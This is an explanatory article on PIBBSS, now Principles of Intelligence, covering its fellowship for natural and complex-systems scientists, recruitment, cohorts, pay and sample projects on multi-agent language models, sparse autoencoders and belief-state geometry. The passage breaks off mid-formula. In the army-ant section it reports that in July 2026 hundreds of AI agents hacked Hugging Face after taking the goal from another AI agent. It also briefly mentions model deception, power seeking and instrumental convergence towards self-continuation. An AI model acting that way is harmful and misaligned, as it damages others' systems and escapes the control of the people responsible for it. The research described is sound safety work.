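# PIBBSS and the recruitment of natural and complex-systems scientists into AI alignment research

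## What is PIBBSS, and why did it look for physicists and biologists?

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a small non-profit that brings scientists from outside computer science into AI safety research. Since 2022 it has run a fellowship of about three months, in which a physicist, neuroscientist, evolutionary biologist or philosopher works on a research project with an AI safety mentor. In January 2024 it also began hosting affiliates, researchers it pays for six months or more to pursue their own plans. The organisation now goes by Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship and most documents about it still use the old name.

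### The alignment problem and its vocabulary

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. AI alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. This is hard because a machine optimises the objective it has, which may not be the one its designers had in mind. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a machine that satisfied its objectives by always driving backward. Many alignment researchers believe that the same failing in a far more capable system could threaten humanity's existence.

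*Alignment*, a short online reference entry, separates the normative question of what people value and want, individually or collectively, from the technical question of how to build those values into a system. Philosophers and social scientists clearly have expertise relevant to the normative question. Machine-learning researchers do most of the technical work because they build the systems. Present AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters repeatedly until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line and nobody can simply read it, so engineers know more about how to produce such systems than about why a given one behaves as it does.

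PIBBSS constantly uses three terms for kinds of alignment research. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI systems built with current machine-learning methods. It includes most interpretability work, along with research on how models learn human values and how they might deceive. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agency, goals and rational decision-making are. In its retrospective on the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS wrote that the purpose of agent foundations is to characterise the forms of agency that designers should steer towards, such as corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction), and those they should steer away from, such as power seeking.

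### The founding idea

The organisers' starting problem was that, in 2021, the AI systems alignment researchers worried about most did not yet exist, so nobody could experiment on them. Researchers could reason from first principles, or they could study things that already behave intelligently, or at least in complex and adaptive ways, and ask what carries over. Brains, ecosystems, languages and institutions all adapt, many of them learn, and some pursue goals in a recognisable sense. PIBBSS opened its call for the first fellows by asking what biological and social systems can teach about designing beneficial AI. It sought evolutionary biologists, ecologists, cognitive scientists, neuroscientists, linguists, sociologists, political economists, legal theorists, media scholars and specialists in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a whole, such as a gas,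 from its many small parts.

Biology had by then already supplied alignment with one of its best-known arguments. Natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, yet the humans it produced do not spend their lives maximising their number of descendants. They want food, company and status, and they use contraception. A training process might likewise select for one objective and produce a system that pursues another. Physics appeals more for its techniques. A neural network has many simple interacting parts, and statistical physicists have tools for studying such systems. PrincInt named two of them when it later advertised research positions in Toronto: mean field theory, which replaces the interactions among the parts with their average effect, and the renormalization group, which tracks how the description of a system changes at larger scales.

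The organisers recruited scientists from other fields, rather than leaving alignment researchers to read some biology, because they thought a useful analogy requires detailed knowledge of both sides, including where the comparison fails, and that hardly anyone has it. Alignment researchers rarely have the years to learn a second science properly, and biologists had little reason to learn about alignment and no obvious way into the field. Looking back on the second fellowship, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran it, said a driving rationale was that many fields beyond computer science had "useful (if not critical)" insights and methods to contribute. They knew of no other programme built specifically to help people from those fields enter technical AI safety research.

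A project proposal from before the first cohort shows how PIBBSS hoped to apply ideas from the natural sciences to AI alignment. Ecologists have long asked why the tropics hold so many species, and some credit the amount of energy that flows through tropical ecosystems. Energy-rich places such as rainforests contain many organisms with rather simple ways of feeding, while places with little energy have fewer species, several of them more versatile. Alignment researchers, meanwhile, were debating whether advanced AI would arrive as general agents or as an ecosystem of specialised services. The proposal was to check whether the ecological pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas, then whether existing formal models of energy flow can reproduce it, and finally whether those models can help explain how plentiful computing power and economic incentives affect the choice between specialised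 services and general agents. The idea is attractive but could fail at any step. The pattern may not generalise beyond the tropics, and even if it does, computing power may not affect AI services the way sunlight affects a forest.

When PIBBSS set out what it called "the PIBBSS bet", it also called for "remaining vigilant about the disanalogies" between natural systems and possible AI designs, and said it was sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake. This caution had some practical effect. In the original design, alignment researchers proposed the projects, so someone who knew the AI side had to find an analogy worth a summer of their time before anyone started on it. The fellow was meant to provide enough detail about the natural system to expose a shallow comparison. The opening retreat near Oxford also included material on telling analogies from disanalogies. This arrangement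 is sensible, but a mentor's enthusiasm is weak evidence that an analogy is sound, and neither specialist is well placed to catch errors in how the two fields are connected. The organisers accepted that most projects might come to little, provided that a few grew into lasting research programmes.

PIBBSS's case for drawing on other sciences changed over the following years. Its first call used the phrase "knowledge transfer", and a year later it described its aim as research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. In a funding appeal that was current in January 2025, it argued mainly for a mature science of AI, using bridges as a comparison. People first built bridges by trial and error, and many collapsed. Centuries later, civil engineers can estimate the probability that a bridge will fail under a given load, but nobody can yet do that for an AI system.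 PIBBSS also cited vaccines, whose safety depends on immunology, microbiology and epidemiology together.

This later account describes two ways to reach a comparable level of assurance. Designers can constrain a system from the top down, so that it can act only in ways specified to be safe. Or scientists can understand systems from the bottom up, well enough to predict how they will behave in training and in use. PIBBSS focused its research on the second approach. It saw the work as urgent because it put significant weight on superintelligent systems arriving within roughly three to fifteen years.

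That choice placed PIBBSS between two camps, and the appeal is frank about its quarrel with each. With the pure theorists, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it shared the conviction that safety needs new concepts, but it thought that they undervalued experiments on present models. It agreed with prosaic researchers that work should start from present models, and then objected to a good deal of what they did:

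- Behavioural evaluations, which test a system only by its outputs, cannot be sufficient in its view.
- Interpretability researchers make too little effort to refute the dull explanation of their findings, and they rely on labels for a network's internal features that may reflect spurious correlations.
- Work on training methods for better behaviour already attracts plenty of industry effort, and is the most prone to chasing benchmark scores.

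These opinions are stated briefly and without much argument, but they help explain recruitment. Under the founding idea, a physicist was valuable for knowing about a natural system that resembles AI in some respect, whereas under the later one a physicist is valuable for knowing what it takes to understand any complicated system, even without an analogy to AI. The older language persists in an undated copy of PrincInt's home page, which describes research that draws on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence.

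### From summer fellowship to Principles of Intelligence

Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. Ammann's research background spans political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science. The fellowship went public on 18 December of that year, according to the dated posts listed on the *PIBBSS* page of LessWrong, the online forum where much alignment research first appears. The Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague and two university-linked initiatives on existential risk, one Swiss and one at Stanford, were partners in the first edition. The first 20 fellows worked from June to September 2022.

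A second cohort followed in the summer of 2023 and a third in 2024, when the programme moved from Prague to London. Between those two cohorts, PIBBSS expanded beyond its summer programme. Its retrospective on the first year had already raised the idea of longer support for people able to do this kind of research independently. According to Ammann and Nešić, in the second half of 2023 the organisation began to favour "more concrete and more inside-view driven research directions", meaning those its own staff judged promising. It advertised for affiliates that October and hosted the first ones in January 2024.

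Ammann then stepped down as director, in the spring of 2024 according to PIBBSS, and the public announcement came on 1 July. In *New Executive Team & Board* she explained that she was joining the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and that she had not considered leaving until the programme's head encouraged her to apply. Her successors were Lucas Teixeira, who took charge of research after a little over eight months at PIBBSS, and Nešić, who had run operations since the autumn of 2022 and continued to do so. Ammann joined a newly formed board and later became its president. The other members were Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had been a fellow in 2023. The funding appeal of January 2025 still names Teixeira and Nešić as the executive team. No later change seems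 to have been announced publicly, but this does not confirm that both still lead the organisation in late 2026.

PIBBSS changed its name sometime between 9 January 2025, when a post about that year's fellowship still used the old one, and mid-January 2026, the application deadline in a notice from "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)". There appears to be no public announcement of the change and no stated reason. The new name drops the words "biological" and "social", which could be read as a sign of the drift from analogies towards a general science of AI. The same notice offered two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematics of interpretability, joint with the Fields Institute in Toronto. But it also invited economists, political theorists and evolutionary biologists to apply for the fellowship, and the old acronym was hard to spell, which could be reason enough for the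 change.

The fellowship returned to London in the summer of 2026. In its call for the next edition, PIBBSS announced its first winter cohort, which is also its first in the Southern Hemisphere. About 20 researchers are due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Applications closed on 20 July, with decisions due by mid-September.

### Who wrote the record

Nearly all public information about PIBBSS comes from PIBBSS itself. The main sources are three retrospectives on its fellowship, published in December 2022, February 2024 and December 2024, which cover the 2022, 2023 and 2024 cohorts respectively. PIBBSS also published calls for applicants, job advertisements and appeals to funders. The people who ran each programme also evaluated it, and they needed to raise money for the next round.

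The retrospectives are more candid than that might suggest. The first lists its failures under their own heading, and the third admits that cutting the closing retreat to save money did more harm than the organisers had expected. But readers can't check most of the judgements, because each retrospective is a shortened version of a fuller account. PIBBSS left individual projects out of the 2022 retrospective. When a commenter asked why there were no links to the work it praised, the reply was that much of it remained unpublished and that a project evaluator could ask for a more detailed report under some conditions of confidentiality. The 2023 retrospective draws on an internal report that PIBBSS describes as extensive, and in the 2024 retrospective PIBBSS offered the full version to funders.

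The praise from fellows and mentors needs similar care, because the organisers chose the quotations from small surveys. In 2022, ten of fourteen mentors responded.

There is little outside testimony about PIBBSS, and most of it comes from its funders. In a short grant notice, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as research on "the parallels between intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems", which is almost exactly how PIBBSS describes itself. Ryan Kidd published an essay in September 2024 on why he had funded PIBBSS, and it drew 21 comments on LessWrong. Funders had more reason than most to look closely at PIBBSS, but they had also already decided to support it.

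Even less is public about the most recent cohorts. No retrospective on the 2025 or 2026 fellowship appears to have been published, and the LessWrong list, which is incomplete, includes none. In its January 2025 appeal, PIBBSS said about 50 researchers had been through the fellowship, and in its call for Cape Town it said more than 73 had, so the programme did continue. There is no comparable public account of what those two dozen or so newcomers worked on or how the organisers thought it went.

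## Who was recruited, and what did the fellowship consist of?

### Finding and choosing applicants

PIBBSS wanted scientists who did not read about AI safety, but it did much of its advertising on sites read by people who did. The calls for the first cohort appeared on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a philanthropic movement that funds a good deal of AI safety work. Few ecologists or linguists read either site. One version of the call also went to a mailing list for computational biologists, and it offered 10 to 12 weeks on a project under an experienced alignment researcher.

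PIBBSS also offered $500 for referring an applicant it accepted and $100 for referring one who reached an interview. The organisers held an online question session for people unsure whether to apply and extended the application deadline by a week, to 23 January 2022.

Later rounds used much the same methods. In *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, Ammann and Nešić (2023) asked readers to spread the word about the second fellowship and scheduled two information sessions at times that together suited most time zones. They linked to a document of ready-made advertisements (PIBBSS, 2023), which contained a full description, a two-sentence version and a last-call notice for others to paste into newsletters. PIBBSS brought back the bounty for 2025, offering $300 for each referral who became a fellow, payable to a charity if the referrer preferred.

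A referral scheme like this only reaches scientists who already know somebody in the AI safety community. That may not matter much if the aim is to find twenty good people a year, but it probably narrows the range of fields they come from. PIBBSS has not published how its applicants heard about the programme, so it is unclear whether the biology list brought in any.

The organisers had expected to interview 20 to 40 people in the first round and accept 5 to 15. PIBBSS received 121 applications, and invited about 60 applicants to complete a work task and about 40 to interview. Twenty people, about 17% of applicants, accepted an offer and became fellows, so PIBBSS may have made slightly more than 20 offers. Comparable figures for later rounds do not seem to be public, so it is hard to check PIBBSS's statement to funders that its pool of candidates has become more talented over the years.

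Mentors proposed the projects in the original design, but projects now start somewhat more from the applicant's expertise. Applicants for the Cape Town round sent a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, if they wished, samples of their work. They did not need to have a project in mind. PIBBSS then held up to three rounds of interviews, in which it discussed their interests, helped them develop a project proposal and looked for a suitable mentor.

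### The fields they came from

PIBBSS published a rough breakdown of the first cohort by background. It published no breakdown for 2023 or 2024, but it did list every fellow's name and project, sometimes with a word or two about their earlier work. The last two columns below are estimates from those descriptions, based on a fellow's own background where a public page gives it and on the subject of the project where none does.

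| Field | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, complex systems, mathematics and computing | about 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Neuroscience and cognitive science | about 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Philosophy | about 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Biology | about 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chemistry | about 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | about 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Computational social science | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI research or journalism, with no other field evident | 0 | 2 | 1 |
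| Total | 20 | 18 | 12 |

The later columns could easily be wrong by one or two in any row, because a fellow's project is an imperfect guide to their training. Decision theory, for example, attracts mathematicians, philosophers and economists. Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow, counts here as a biologist because PIBBSS describes him as coming from biomedical research, but his project was entirely about the internal workings of language models. Other fellows may have similar, undocumented histories.

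The 2022 figures are more reliable. About 12 of the 20 fellows were natural or complex-systems scientists, if neuroscientists and the one chemist are included. Philosophers were the largest group, although philosophy was not among the ten fields PIBBSS listed in its first public call. Linguistics, sociology, legal theory and media studies were on that list, but none appears in the breakdown of fellows. Philosophers may have been easier to find, since many already take part in discussions on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Philosophical work on agency and rationality is also easier to relate to alignment than media studies is.

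Judging by its whole applicant pool, PIBBSS thought it had been particularly good at attracting people from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences. It rated its results in biology and computational social science as acceptable. It said it had done badly in the theoretical social sciences (legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology) and called this a missed opportunity.

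The second cohort also had few people who studied society. The exceptions included Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Ninell Oldenburg, who built simulations in which artificial agents learn a group's social norms. Ammann and Nešić still believed that social systems had lessons to offer, but said "it just so happens" that they had gained more traction with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

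The organisers did not say whether social scientists failed to apply, applied and fell short, or turned down offers, and each would call for a different remedy. They wrote that most of the cohort's work focused on intelligent behaviour in natural or biological systems, as opposed to social ones, which slightly overstates it. About six of the 18 projects clearly drew on brains, organisms or evolution, including one by Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. Many of the others were about decision theory, the philosophy of agency or the behaviour of language models.

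By 2024 the mathematical side was the best represented, with half of the 12 fellows in the first row of the table. Among them was Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. Another fellow, the journalist Shaun Raviv, studied AI safety to prepare for writing about it. PIBBSS seems to have noticed the narrowing, since it described diversity of research directions as the programme's usual strength and resolved to balance them better in future.

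One step towards that was a track for research on cooperation within the 2025 fellowship, paid for by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. The track had room for up to six fellows, who would share everything else with the main cohort. PIBBSS suggested that it would suit behavioural economists, political scientists, organisational psychologists and anthropologists, as well as game theorists and biologists who study collective behaviour. This gave social scientists a more specific reason to apply than an open invitation had. It is not known how many of them took part.

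The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total. A copy of PrincInt's home page that seems to predate the summer of 2026 lists 73 alumni, which would put the 2025 cohort at about 23 if that total counts only fellows and excludes the 2026 cohort. The same page gives a normal cohort size of about 20. PIBBSS appears not to have published a list of the fellows' fields for 2025 or 2026.

PIBBSS's calls for applications have become broader. The 2025 call added mathematics, philosophy and engineering, fields from which PIBBSS was already admitting people, to its usual list. The Cape Town call lists mathematics first and also includes linguistics, media studies and the humanities in general. A call this broad is probably a poor guide to who will be chosen.

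### More senior fellows

The change in seniority is clearer than the change in fields. PIBBSS asked for graduate-level research experience or its equivalent from the start, but it made exceptions in 2022. Fellows with little experience had a harder time and needed more structure than the programme gave them. The organisers expected to take fewer junior applicants after that, though they still thought one could sometimes be worth the risk.

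According to Ammann and Nešić, the average fellow in 2023 was typically a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher, with about three more years of research experience than the average in 2022. They did not explain how they had counted the years. PIBBSS reported that average seniority rose again in 2024 and said this had led to more sophisticated and complete research. In its appeal to funders, written around the end of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS said its researchers ranged from "mid-PhD to Professor" and presented this as an advantage over other AI safety training programmes, most of which focus on people early in their careers.

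There are good reasons for this programme to prefer experienced people. Its founding idea depends on fellows who know their own field well enough to see where a comparison with AI fails, and second-year doctoral students often do not. The fellowship also lasts only three months, and someone who has already published several projects has a better chance of finishing another in that time while learning a new subject.

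Recruiting senior researchers also has drawbacks, which PIBBSS had encountered in its first year. Some of the 2022 fellows had other academic or professional obligations, which limited their time for projects and influenced what they chose to work on. PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives also led people to aim for journal papers, which take a long time to appear, when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers within weeks. It said it would be more careful about accepting people in that position. But postdocs and assistant professors need journal papers more than almost anyone, so a programme that recruits them must accept some of these problems. The later calls specify a full-time commitment or full-time funding, though the 2024 cohort still had one part-time member.

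In all its recent calls, PIBBSS has mainly sought doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but has also encouraged people with comparable research experience to apply, whatever their credentials.

### From the reading group to the symposium

Before the summer, the first fellows took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk, which most of them had never studied in technical detail. They then met their mentors and some outside guests at a retreat near Oxford. Several sessions there covered reasons to worry about advanced AI, including instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. Lectures introduced two areas of mathematics that alignment researchers often use: information theory, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and the theory of reinforcement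 learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The remaining sessions covered how to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet and open research questions that fellows might take up.

The retreat covered a lot, but PIBBSS concluded that it had not taught enough machine learning for the fellows working on present-day systems. It planned to add material on learning algorithms and interpretability.

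After the retreat, each fellow worked on a project with a mentor. There were 14 mentors for 20 fellows in 2022 and 11 for 18 in 2023. Past mentors include the established alignment researchers John Wentworth, Abram Demski and Jan Kulveit. The amount of guidance varied widely. One mentor in 2023 said that his fellow mostly reported the week's findings at their meetings, while he offered encouragement, contacts and resources. Another said that an excellent result had needed very little effort from him. Both comments come from testimonials selected by the organisers, but they fit a cohort of experienced researchers who needed an introduction to the field more than supervision.

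A few of the 2023 fellows had no mentor. Ammann and Nešić allowed this only when they were excited about the proposed research and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. They later judged that the arrangement had worked and saw it as a partial answer to the field's shortage of mentors. This is some evidence that fellows chosen for their independence can do well without a mentor, but it doesn't show that the average fellow could, and the organisers did not claim that it did.

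Alongside their projects, fellows had weekly check-ins, optional co-working sessions and a talk roughly every two weeks. The speakers came from both alignment research and other fields. In 2022 they included Alex Turner, an alignment researcher; Michael Levin, a biologist who spoke about agency at different levels of living systems; and Simon DeDeo, who spoke about the theory of explanation. In its call for 2024, PIBBSS also mentioned an event it had helped to organise with the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

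The second retreat of 2022 took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended, alongside a summer school on AI alignment. Fellows presented their work for criticism and practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement they tried it on was whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human cognition than in cells.

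The first fellowship had no closing symposium, and its main weakness was that too few results reached anyone else. For 2023 the organisers therefore introduced project reports, which each fellow wrote at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, the progress so far and the "theory of change", meaning how the work might eventually reduce the risk from AI. It also included a pre-mortem, in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and asks why. This is a sensible exercise for anyone applying an idea from one science to another, because they have to say where the transfer is most likely to fail.

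The year ended with a symposium where fellows presented their projects to people from outside the programme. It drew about 170 unique visitors. Recordings of the talks went online, so for the first time outsiders could see most of a cohort's work without waiting for papers.

Ammann and Nešić were considerably happier with the research of 2023 than with that of 2022, and gave part of the credit to the reports. The reports may have helped, but the fellows were also more experienced that year, and they all lived and worked in Prague for the second half of the programme. One of them wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages there in about six weeks. Because these changes all came in the same summer, it is impossible to tell how much the reports contributed. They took little staff time, since the whole programme ran on the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, shared between two people,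 with some outside help on applications and reading groups.

### Changes in place and pay

The 2024 fellows spent the full three months together at LISA, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in London. They liked the free meals and being around many people working hard on related problems. PIBBSS also hired a programme director, Clem von Stengel, who used the location to bring in researchers based nearby. This was also the year without a closing retreat. In their suggestions at the end, fellows and mentors asked for more cohesion within the cohort, more technical help with experiments and more structured support afterwards. The request for more cohesion is slightly surprising after three months in one building. The missing retreat may have contributed, or perhaps the fellows mixed less with each other because there were dozens of other interesting people around.

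| Edition | Place | Stipend and support | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Remote, with an optional stay in Prague | $3,000 a month, with help towards travel and accommodation | First edition, with two retreats |
| Summer 2023 | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Accommodation in Prague; no stipend figure found | Added the residency, project reports and symposium |
| Summer 2024 | LISA office, London | No stipend figure found | Added a programme director; cut the closing retreat |
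| Summer 2025 | Berkeley or London, undecided when the call went out | $3,000 a month, plus $1,000 for housing if the fellow had to move | Added the cooperative AI track |
| Summer 2026 | London | $4,000 a month, plus housing support | None announced |
| November 2026 to February 2027 | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, plus accommodation, workday meals and one return flight | First winter edition; opening and closing retreats |

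Principles of Intelligence raised the monthly stipend to $4,000 for the 2026 London programme but returned to the 2022 figure for Cape Town, although it will now provide housing directly and pay for the flight. Over three months, a fellow receives between $9,000 and $12,000 before any housing support. Most of the programme's cost is for things other than the stipend. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS estimated that one additional fellow costs about $30,000, but warned that this was approximate and might be too high.

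The calls give a single rate for everyone, so a professor apparently receives the same as a doctoral student. This may be more than the student usually earns, but it almost certainly isn't more than the professor does. PrincInt pays more when it wants to attract established mathematicians. Its six-week residency in applied mathematics, run in London with a partner called Iliad, offers between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on experience, so the most experienced participants can earn more than fellows do in half the time. Academics who join the fellowship must either have another salary or want to do the work enough to accept less money.

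The summer dates probably helped, because universities in Europe and North America teach least from June to September. The Cape Town programme runs during the northern teaching year, so a lecturer in London or Toronto would need leave to attend. Its dates fall largely within the long vacation in much of the southern hemisphere.

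## Which kinds of expertise proved usable, and what did they produce?

PIBBSS seems to have publicly compared kinds of research only once, in an appendix to its review of the 2022 fellowship, where it sorted that year's 18 projects into six areas and judged how they had gone.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | Organisers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | about 5 | 4 | Among the most consistent |
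| Complex systems | about 4 | 3 | Among the most consistent |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 | 2 | Among the most consistent |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 | 5 | Largest difficulties |
| Experiments in prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | No separate judgement |
| Ethics of present-day machine learning | 2 | 2 | No separate judgement |

The first three areas made up about half the projects, and the organisers thought that roughly half of those, or four or five projects, had generated "research momentum", a phrase they did not define. They gave no such fraction for prosaic alignment, but said that progress there varied more and that mentors were less excited about it afterwards. The prosaic projects that succeeded mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS called this a strong correlation, but it is based on only a handful of people.

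The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. Decision theorists, complex-systems scientists and cognitive scientists already study agency, adaptation and representation, in much the same terms as the alignment researchers who mentored them. PIBBSS thought its contribution in these fields was to nudge researchers towards the questions that matter for alignment.

Evolutionary biologists working on neural networks had no such common language. Before a biologist can apply a result about natural selection to network training, someone has to decide what corresponds to the organism, the population and the inherited trait. The usual training method adjusts a single network step by step, so it has no obvious population of competing variants. PIBBSS concluded that nobody yet understood the correspondence well enough, and that fellows had to build new concepts before they could use their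 existing ones.

This explanation is convincing, but it makes the successes less impressive. A decision theorist who spends a summer on decision theory will probably make some progress anywhere, which doesn't show that an idea has crossed from one field to another. PIBBSS also acknowledged that work in the first three areas mostly helps alignment indirectly, by helping people foresee AI behaviour and feeding into later research. So outsiders found it easiest to contribute in the areas furthest from a practical method for making AI safe.

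Reports from the second cohort fit the same pattern. Martín Soto studied how an agent should choose policies when it is uncertain about logic, and devised an algorithm that had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. An interpretability fellow, quoted anonymously by Ammann and Nešić, learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use for interpretability.

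PIBBSS nevertheless moved towards present-day AI systems, and reported that its 2024 fellows engaged with them more than the 2023 fellows had. Ryan Kidd, explaining his donation on the PIBBSS funding appeal page, thought the organisation might be giving up speculative basic research for mainstream interpretability. He said this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". The four researchers below all worked on neural networks, or on groups of them, but differed a good deal in what they brought from their own sciences.

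### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, fit PIBBSS's founding idea as closely as anyone, because he knew one natural system extremely well and thought it held a warning for AI developers. *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety* (Carruthers, 2024), a blog post for Advai, the AI-testing company that later took Lutz on, describes how Lutz began as an architect interested in structures that form without central control, then did a doctorate at Princeton on army ants. These ants link their bodies into bridges that shorten a route, and into scaffolds that catch ants and prey as they fall. Each ant senses only what is near it, yet the colony hunts so effectively that it soon exhausts the prey around it.

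Lutz attributes this to natural selection acting on the colony as a whole. Worker ants don't reproduce, so a trait spreads if it helps the colony, whether or not any ant benefits. He thinks something similar could happen with AI. If developers optimise a system of many interacting agents for its overall performance, the system might become very good at something harmful even though no single agent intends it or "knows" about it.

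For his fellowship project, *How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? Look to the ants*, Lutz ran a range of experiments to find out what a group of language models might be able to do that a single, more powerful model could not. Ammann and Nešić described the question in their review of the year but gave no results, and Lutz does not seem to have published a paper on it.

Carruthers describes an early experiment from Lutz's next job, based on the children's game of whispering a message along a line. It used 8 to 16 agents, each run by a language model. One agent started with the true answer and the others guessed at random. The agents then talked in pairs, changing partners each round. If every conversation went perfectly, the number of agents who knew the truth could double each round, reaching all 16 after four. Instead, several false versions quickly emerged. The post doesn't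 say which models the researchers used or how often false versions displaced the true one, and a company that sells AI testing has an interest in such a finding.

That experiment doesn't depend on ants, and a psychologist who studies rumours could have designed it. Studying ants gave Lutz a reason to expect trouble from groups and some practice in modelling them. But ants are an obviously imperfect comparison for language models, because workers in a colony are closely related and individually simple, while a single language model can hold a conversation and argue a case.

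Others have since found stronger evidence that groups of models behave differently from single ones. In a PNAS paper, Ariel Flint, Luca Maria Aiello, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Andrea Baronchelli found that the number of agents in a group can amplify a bias, create one where none existed, or lead the group to the opposite of what each agent would choose alone.

The subject became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, reports that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. People now commonly call those agents a swarm. But according to *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post prompted by the incident, it is still unclear whether understanding such behaviour will require the science of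 swarms, economics, sociology or something else. Lutz had picked an important question three years earlier, but his expertise has not yet done much to answer it.

### Cancer biology and the features of a language model

Matthew Clarke brought techniques from biology to his 2024 fellowship, without claiming that AI resembles a living thing. According to his own profile, he used computational network models during his doctorate at Cambridge to look for better drug combinations for breast cancer. He then worked at University College London on predicting how cancers evolve resistance to treatment.

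His project concerned one of the main tools of interpretability. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and seems to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers. A common explanation is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm because only a few concepts are active at once.

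A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to recover these directions. Engineers train it to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, while using only a few for any one word. People can often label a latent, for example as "months of the year". Researchers can interpret each latent separately if latents are active independently of one another, but if they tend to be active together, some may only make sense as a group.

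Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested this on two small, publicly available models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, for which others had already trained autoencoders. Their method had three main steps:

1. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token (a word or part of a word), using a sample of about two million tokens for GPT-2 Small.
2. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents were active by the number on which at least one was. This stops latents that are active almost everywhere from seeming related to everything.
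3. They drew the latents as a network, with a link between each pair that had occurred together, and removed the weakest links until no connected group contained more than 200 latents.

Biologists group genes that are active together in much the same way, which would explain how Clarke's training helped. The team also compared the counts with the values expected if the latents were independent, based on the product of their individual probabilities.

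Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters. In one cluster from Gemma, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" were active in different proportions for phrases in between, from "many of" to "almost all of". In another, from GPT-2 Small, the latents corresponded to different meanings of "how", and more than one was active when the meaning was ambiguous. The team suggested that such clusters might help measure a model's uncertainty about what a user means, which would be useful for safety.

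The team compared seven sizes of autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, from 768 latents to 49,152, and found that clusters became smaller and rarer in the larger ones. On his website's page for the project, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke takes this as a sign that clustering is a feature of small autoencoders with coarse latents. PIBBSS made a bolder claim in its review, crediting him with discovering that latents show "heavy-tailed co-occurrence patterns rather than independence" and saying that this challenged basic assumptions about autoencoders. Clarke's own account, in which most latents can still be interpreted one at a time, is a better guide to what he found.

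At the end of 2024, PIBBSS said that Clarke was preparing the results for publication. The work is available as a long LessWrong post, with public code and a website for exploring the clusters, but no journal or conference version seems to have appeared.

The underlying problem is still open, and Levine lists it among his problems for mathematicians. The classical results that guarantee recovery of the true directions assume that the features are well spread out, but features in real networks tend to occur together. He asks when an autoencoder would still find the right directions, and when it would merge two that often appear together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the set of active latents as a whole. It includes preliminary evidence that such sets are meaningful, but also evidence that changes in a text's meaning and changes in the set don't match well. Clarke had therefore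 found a real difficulty within three months of arriving from another field, although existing tools and experienced co-authors must have helped.

### Neuroscience and the theory of prediction

Adam Shai, an affiliate rather than a fellow, produced the result that PIBBSS advertises most. He had studied the brain for more than a decade, with a doctorate from Caltech and a research post at Stanford, but the theory he applied to neural networks was computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study prediction in chaotic systems. It describes the minimum information an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible.

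Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrated the idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a source that endlessly repeats three steps: a 0, a 1, and then a coin flip that gives either. Someone who starts listening at a random moment doesn't know which step the source has reached. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a coin flip, because the coin gives a 1 only half the time. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the coin, so the listener knows that a 0 comes next.

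The listener's belief at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the source. A formula gives the new belief η′ after the listener sees a symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

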